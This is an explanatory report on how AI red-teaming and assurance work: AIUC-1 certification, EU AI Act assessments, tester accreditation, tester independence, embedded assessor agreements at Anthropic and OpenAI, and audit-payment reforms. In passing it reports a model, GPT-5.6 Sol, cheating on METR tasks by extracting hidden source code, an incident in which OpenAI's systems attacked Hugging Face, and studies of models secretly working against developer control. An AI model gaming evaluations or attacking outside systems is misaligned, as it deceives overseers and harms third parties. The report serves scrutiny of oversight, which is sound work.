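Of the four, only a product certificate can require somebody to attack the product being sold. AIUC-1, the scheme in BlackLine's announcement, does require this. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. It has more than 50 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

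*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm to audit against the AIUC-1 standard. After the client chooses an agent, AIUC looks for gaps and helps the client close them. It then attacks the agent to see whether it leaks data, follows hostile instructions, misuses its tools or makes things up. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. According to Sensiba, another auditing firm, the auditor must examine production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before certification.

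*Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sent to the international Financial Stability Board, uses the risk of an agent issuing an unauthorised refund to show how the two kinds of evidence fit together. Under one group of requirements, the company being assessed shows how it has configured the agent's tools and what transaction limits it has set, and produces records of the agent's tool calls. Under another, a tester tries to make the agent take an unauthorised action, which can reveal flaws that the documents don't show.

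This makes AIUC-1 much better evidence about a product than ISO/IEC 42001 is. But a buyer can't learn from the certificate alone how many prompts the testers used against each risk or how many worked. If 3,000 independent prompts aimed at data leaks had all failed, the success rate for prompts like those would probably be below 0.1%. If the 3,000 were spread evenly over ten risks, only 300 would target leaks, and the limit for leaks would be about 1%. The buyer needs the counts from the report, along with the judge's error rates.

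Some AIUC-1 requirements don't involve an attack. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance schemes for years, advises buyers to look closely at the sections on safety and society, because they include matters of judgment where "documentation alone can satisfy the requirement". He also notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor chooses what to submit and can leave out its riskiest agent.

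Suppose a supplier certifies a version of the salary chatbot that can read only public help pages. The company then buys the same product and connects it to its personnel files. The supplier's certificate may be genuine and current, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot would leak salaries, because the version tested had no access to them.

AIUC makes much the same argument about tests of a bare model, which it says "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". Its submission to the Financial Stability Board lists changes that should lead a bank to reassess an AI system, including a new model version, a changed system prompt, different data sources, extra tools, wider permissions and a new group of customers. The list is also a good one to apply to AIUC's own certificates. Most commercial agents will go through several of these changes in a year.

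An AIUC-1 certificate covers a specific product for 12 months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a company that holds one. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains that the standard also calls for outside tests of several kinds of risk at least every three months. A supplier that replaces its model the day after a test could sell the new version for nearly three months before the next outside test. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

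AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents it certifies. Its founders argue that the insurance keeps AIUC honest, because it would lose money if certified agents caused harm. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* objects that AIUC earns commission on the insurance and doesn't carry the full risk. If so, the incentive is weaker than the founders suggest. Mindgard has its own interest in the matter, because it sells red teaming and competes for some of the same budgets.

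As part of certification, AIUC helps the client close gaps, which probably makes products safer. But ISO/IEC 17065 bars a product certifier from acting as a consultant to its clients, because people find it hard to fail work they advised on. AIUC-1 has no outside accreditation that would impose such a rule. Outsiders can't tell whether this dual role has affected any result, but it would help to know what share of applicants end up certified. If nearly all do, a certificate does little to separate good products from bad. For instance, if 95% of secure agents and 60% of insecure ones passed, a buyer who began at even odds should be only 61% confident that a certified agent is secure.

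*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American Institute of CPAs joined AIUC in October 2026 in offering what the two call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The institute governs SOC 2, a widely used type of audit report on how service companies protect data. As an established professional body, it could make the audits stricter, but whether the attacks become more independent depends on who runs them.

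### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must go through a conformity assessment before a company can sell it in the EU. The assessment resembles product certification and checks the system against the Act's requirements. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of medical devices. A chatbot that answers questions from company documents would probably not be high-risk, but the same model would be if the company used it to rank job applicants.

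For most of the uses that the EU AI Act lists, including hiring, the provider checks its own system and paperwork, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, assess some biometric systems and products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. A CE mark on hiring software therefore usually means that the provider has declared its own product compliant. A false declaration has legal consequences, but the mark doesn't show that an independent tester attacked the system.

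Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the part closest to red teaming. As The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.15* restates it, high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and must resist outsiders' attempts to alter how they behave. *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline*, by Synack, which sells security testing, concludes that companies must demonstrate that their systems withstand real attacks, and that governance documents alone won't be enough. The point about documents is well supported. But the article doesn't define "appropriate" by a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of attempts, so two suppliers could both comply after tests of very different strength.

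As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applied its high-risk rules to most listed uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in already regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A supplier who uses an EU deadline to sell a test should be able to say which date applies to the buyer's system and why. The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, so a declaration from before a major redesign doesn't cover the redesigned system.

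### "Mapped to OWASP" and "aligned with NIST"

Many red-teaming reports label each attack with a category from OWASP's lists of AI risks or from the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards agency. The labels help readers navigate the report, but they aren't certification, because nobody from OWASP or NIST has looked at the product or the test. As Zeltser notes, NIST's framework is guidance and has no direct route to a certificate.

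Mapping one framework to another helps businesses avoid duplicated work. The AI Verify Foundation has published "crosswalks" between its own testing framework and NIST's, so that a business operating in both Singapore and the United States can see where the two frameworks overlap. Mapping becomes a problem when a supplier treats a match between two documents as a test result.

The Art of Service maps Article 15 of the AI Act to 34 requirements in ten other frameworks, and calls evidence that a company already holds for one of them a "starting point". One of the 34 is a SOC 2 criterion about managing processing capacity. Planning server capacity well is relevant to robustness, since an overloaded system can fail, but it doesn't protect against hostile instructions in documents. A salesperson could still truthfully say that the company's SOC 2 work "maps to Article 15".

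Coverage claims have the same weakness. A vendor can claim that its scanner covers all ten OWASP categories even if it runs only one prompt in each. If all ten prompts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate in any one category is 95%, which is no reassurance. If 20 independent prompts per category all failed, the bound would be about 14%. A buyer should ask for the number of attempts and successes in each category, and which categories the tester skipped.

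### The case for certificates, and against

Certificates exist because most buyers can't judge a tester for themselves. The UK roadmap counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which includes audits and governance tools as well as red-teaming. A hospital or a small bank can't interview them all. If a trusted body has checked that a firm has trained staff, a written method and some evidence for its conclusions, the buyer can rule out firms that have none of these. This makes procurement quicker and helps good small firms compete with well-known ones.

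The roadmap also concluded in September 2025 that the quality of certificates already on sale was hard to establish, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certifications of competence in AI assurance. It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

It weighed three ways to improve matters, and deliberately left the certification of AI products out.

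| Route | What it might achieve | What the UK government saw as the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individual professionals | firms can show that their staff have the right skills | needs courses and an agreed definition of the job |
| Certify assurance processes, such as a bias audit | similar methods from one provider to the next | slow, costly and hard to update |
| Accredit assurance firms | an independent mark of competence | few standards to accredit them against |

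The government chose to start by certifying people because it judged the market too immature for the other two. It said that certifying processes now "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". This objection is strong in red teaming, where researchers still disagree on basic questions such as whether a vague, half-useful answer counts as a successful attack. A certificate based on one definition would make that question look settled.

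Certification can also be slow and expensive. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and the price keeps many firms out. An AI model can be out of date by the time such a process ends. Slow certification could also discourage testers from improving their methods, because a firm that needs new approval for each change has a reason to keep using old attacks.

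The newer schemes avoid some of these problems. AI TAP is free and its certificate expires after a year, and AIUC-1 certification takes weeks. But faster audits may be less credible. Zeltser notes that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC 2.

Standards bodies are also trying to raise the quality of auditors. National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers* reported that BSI had published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for organisations that audit AI management systems, and warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells such audits, so it gains if buyers avoid its unaccredited rivals, but the roadmap's findings suggest the warning was fair. Accountants would also like to use their existing standards. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality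 assurance models* (2025), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, quotes its head of technology policy as saying that ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work, can already apply to AI, but that people disagree about whether it is enough.

### Do accredited testers find more?

Accreditation would be most useful if accredited firms missed fewer weaknesses than other firms. That is plausible but so far unsupported. CREST's announcements and the AI Verify Foundation's description of AI TAP explain what a firm must show to become accredited, but give no figures comparing what accredited and other firms find. The first AI TAP accreditations date only from October 2026, so there has been little time to collect any.

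Someone could check whether accredited firms find more flaws by giving accredited and unaccredited firms the same system with planted flaws and counting what each group finds. Each group would need about 107 independent attempts to find a flaw for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share found from 65% to 80%. That would take 11 firms per group looking for ten flaws each, or about 20 if results within a firm are mildly correlated, but AI TAP has accredited only five. The organisers should also plant some harmless features that look like flaws, because a firm could otherwise score well by reporting everything it sees.

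Such a trial wouldn't show that accreditation had improved the firms' testing, since the firms that apply may have been better already. A mark that reliably identifies good testers is useful to buyers either way, but the bodies that run the schemes would want to know whether their requirements improve testing or only add paperwork.

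## Who pays the tester and who controls the report

An accredited firm may know how to test an AI system, but its client usually chooses it, pays it and decides who sees the report. Suppose the supplier of the salary chatbot hires such a firm and limits the test to questions typed into the chat window. The firm finds two minor leaks, the supplier fixes them, and its website announces that "independent experts found no serious vulnerabilities". Even if the testers did excellent work and the statement is true, a buyer can't tell from it that the test included no hostile documents.

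### Four meanings of "independent"

A tester can be independent in its ownership, its pay, its choice of tests or its right to publish. Many testers are independent in some of these ways but not others.

Separate ownership means the tester doesn't belong to the company whose product it tests, or to another company that profits from a particular result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

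A tester's pay is independent if the fee is the same whatever the tester finds. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, some decline, and payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to soften findings, but a firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason not to embarrass its client.

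Testers' freedom to choose tests and publish findings matters because a client that sets the scope can keep them away from the weakest part of the system, and one that controls publication can keep bad findings private. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released with its 2025 post, assessors had to get written approval before publishing, and anything they learned from an unreleased model counted as confidential.

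METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked under terms like these when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the write-up. METR (2026) understood informally that they were checking only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's candour is a good reason to trust what it published, but readers can't infer from it what other assessors might have left unpublished under similar contracts.

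### How a sound test can support a misleading claim

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol also show why it matters who chooses the published figure. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. A company that controlled the report could have published only the figure that suited it.

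Narrow scope can mislead in the same way. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of evaluation and would gain from wider access, but its argument is sound, because testing the finished model reveals little about what earlier versions did inside the company.

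Selective release is harder to spot because each published report can be complete. In the GreyZone study, three of the services missed a demonstrated weakness in 35% of single runs. Suppose a supplier hires four testers with that miss rate, their errors are independent, and the system has one such weakness. There is then an 82% chance that at least one tester finds nothing, and the supplier can publish that report alone.

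| What the buyer sees | Probability of the weakness, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| one clean report from a tester chosen in advance | 26% |
| one clean report, picked from four | 45% |
| four clean reports out of four | 1.5% |

Real testers tend to miss the same things, so the gaps would be smaller in practice. Buyers should still ask how many tests the supplier commissioned in the past year and whether they can see all of them.

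A public summary can also leave out uncertainty. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a fuller version, which METR read in private, had a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording was defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, which "roughly two" would have conveyed better than "less than two".

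### Testers that belong to sellers

Several well-known testing vendors now belong to companies that also sell other products. OpenAI bought Promptfoo in 2026. Cisco announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence in August 2024, Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025, and F5 announced in September 2025 that it would buy CalypsoAI.

| Tester | Owner | What else the owner sells | Result that would help the owner |
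|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | AI models | few findings on OpenAI's models, many on rivals' |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | network security and AI defences | many findings before a sale, few after it |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | security software, including AI filters | the same |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | application security and AI filters | the same |

A tester that also sells filters gains from false positives in the first test, because each finding is a reason to buy, and from false negatives once the customer has installed the filter. It could produce both without dishonesty, by testing with the kinds of attack its filter happens to block best. If the retest reuses those attacks, it will overstate how much the filter improves protection against outside attackers.

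These conflicts are reasons to check the results, but they don't show that any of the four tools is biased. A model developer that owns a tester can also improve it, because the developer sees many attacks that outsiders don't.

Promptfoo's open-source code lets anyone see which attacks it contains, run the same ones against OpenAI's models and a competitor's, and keep using an old version if a new one looks worse. But by default Promptfoo's servers generate many of the attacks and grade the replies, and a customer can't tell from the code on its own machine how those servers behave or when they change. The grader's error rates could also differ between companies' models in a way that favors one of them. To check for this, a buyer would have to compare the grades with human labels for each company's models.

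Switching to another open-source tool doesn't remove the problem. NVIDIA maintains Garak and Microsoft created PyRIT, and both companies sell AI products.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors publish

In the autumn of 2026, two of the largest AI developers brought outside assessors into their offices. Most buyers will never negotiate this kind of access, but the agreements are unusually public and show which terms determine what a report's readers learn.

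Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication.

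A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The table draws on their announcements and on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Agreement | Scope | Limits on publication |
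|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | risk assessments, with employee-like access | no veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | six people for four months, on whether models secretly work against their developers' control | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with METR setting priorities within the agreed access | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
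| OpenAI and Transluce | six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | analysis of models' internals to help monitor and debug training | mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish findings |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards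 yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but a true and damaging remark could stay out of the report if no document supports it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

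The restriction on Transluce could matter more, because its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can publish results only about released models. If they found deception in the internal model and none in the released ones, the public report would leave out the deception. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company would know about it. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves which staff take part. Transluce will also report what further access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

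Delaying publication involves a similar compromise. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before they are published. Security researchers commonly allow this, because publishing a working attack before a fix helps attackers. There is less reason to delay a general conclusion that a company's monitoring is weak, and after a few months the report may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

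An assessment METR finished two weeks after Anthropic's announcement shows how much redaction can remove. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

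Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since details of how to speed up research are valuable to competitors. Readers therefore have METR's judgment but only part of the evidence for it.

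METR could share its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This right to describe the gaps is probably the most useful term in any of these agreements, because without it a heavily cut report can look complete. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

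A company buying a chatbot can ask for a smaller version of the same terms. The contract should let the tester state what the client excluded from testing, what the client removed from the report and whether the removals affect the conclusions. If a supplier will show only a summary, the buyer can ask to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement.

### The developers' own account of outside testing

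The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Its report on third-party assessments describes practices among its member firms, which are the companies being assessed.

The Frontier Model Forum lists three purposes for outside assessments. "Confirmation" means checking the developer's work by repeating its tests or examining whether its evidence supports its conclusions. "Robustness" means testing the same safety claim by different methods, including adversarial attacks. "Supplementation" means providing skills or staff the developer lacks, such as biologists who can design a test for weapons risks.

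A biologist who helped design a company's test has supplemented the company's work, and the company shouldn't present that help as independent confirmation. Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks closest to supplementation, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

The report is much looser about independence. It lists "independence of judgment" among the marks of a good assessment, but allows a developer's own staff to take part in open-ended testing if they are sufficiently separate from the team whose work they check. Developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look, and assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary. The report leaves funding models and rules for sharing findings to future work, and excludes wider auditing practices and regulatory compliance. It is a fair guide to what developers want from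 outside testers, but a buyer can't use it to determine whether a tester could have published unfavorable findings.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid auditors

The best evidence on whether these arrangements change what auditors report comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, much as a software company chooses and pays a red team.

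Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with a state pollution regulator and 473 plants. They randomly chose about half the plants for new audit rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

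Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, which suggests that false reports had let plants avoid cleaning up.

Because the plants were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that the new rules caused the change. It doesn't show which rule contributed most, since random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements were introduced together. An AI company that only moved its testers' fees into a central pool shouldn't expect an 80% drop in false reports.

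The parallel with AI red teaming is closest when a client chooses and pays the tester and nobody repeats the tester's work. A group of buyers could copy much of the design. They could pay into a common fund, draw a tester at random from a list such as Singapore's five accredited firms, and have a second team recheck some of the reported findings and some of the failed attacks on a saved copy of the system. Planted flaws would provide another check, and the testers' pay could depend partly on how many of these flaws they found and how few false alarms they raised.

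But the Gujarat auditors were misreporting a measurement with a legal limit. AI testers have no agreed limit to report against, and a supplier that chose the scope can mislead buyers with an accurate report. Random assignment wouldn't help with that unless someone else also set the scope. There is also no comparable evidence that AI testers falsify results, so reform could achieve less than it did in Gujarat.

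Refusing payment doesn't remove every incentive to please the developer. METR and Transluce take no fee for their embedded work, but they still need access, and a developer that disliked a report could decline to renew it. Publishing what access an assessor requested and what the developer refused would at least make such a refusal visible.

### What Illinois will require

The agreements above are all voluntary. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or is providing meaningful oversight.

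In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement removes one weakness of the voluntary agreements, which let a developer stop inviting auditors after a bad report.

The word "independent" needs the same scrutiny in a law as in an advertisement. A rule could bar auditors from owning shares in a developer, but if the developer still picked and paid its auditor, the arrangement would resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. The audits' value to the public will also depend on how much of each report the developer can withhold. Because the duty falls on large frontier developers, a company that builds a salary chatbot on someone else's model shouldn't expect the model developer's audit to cover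 the chatbot's document permissions.
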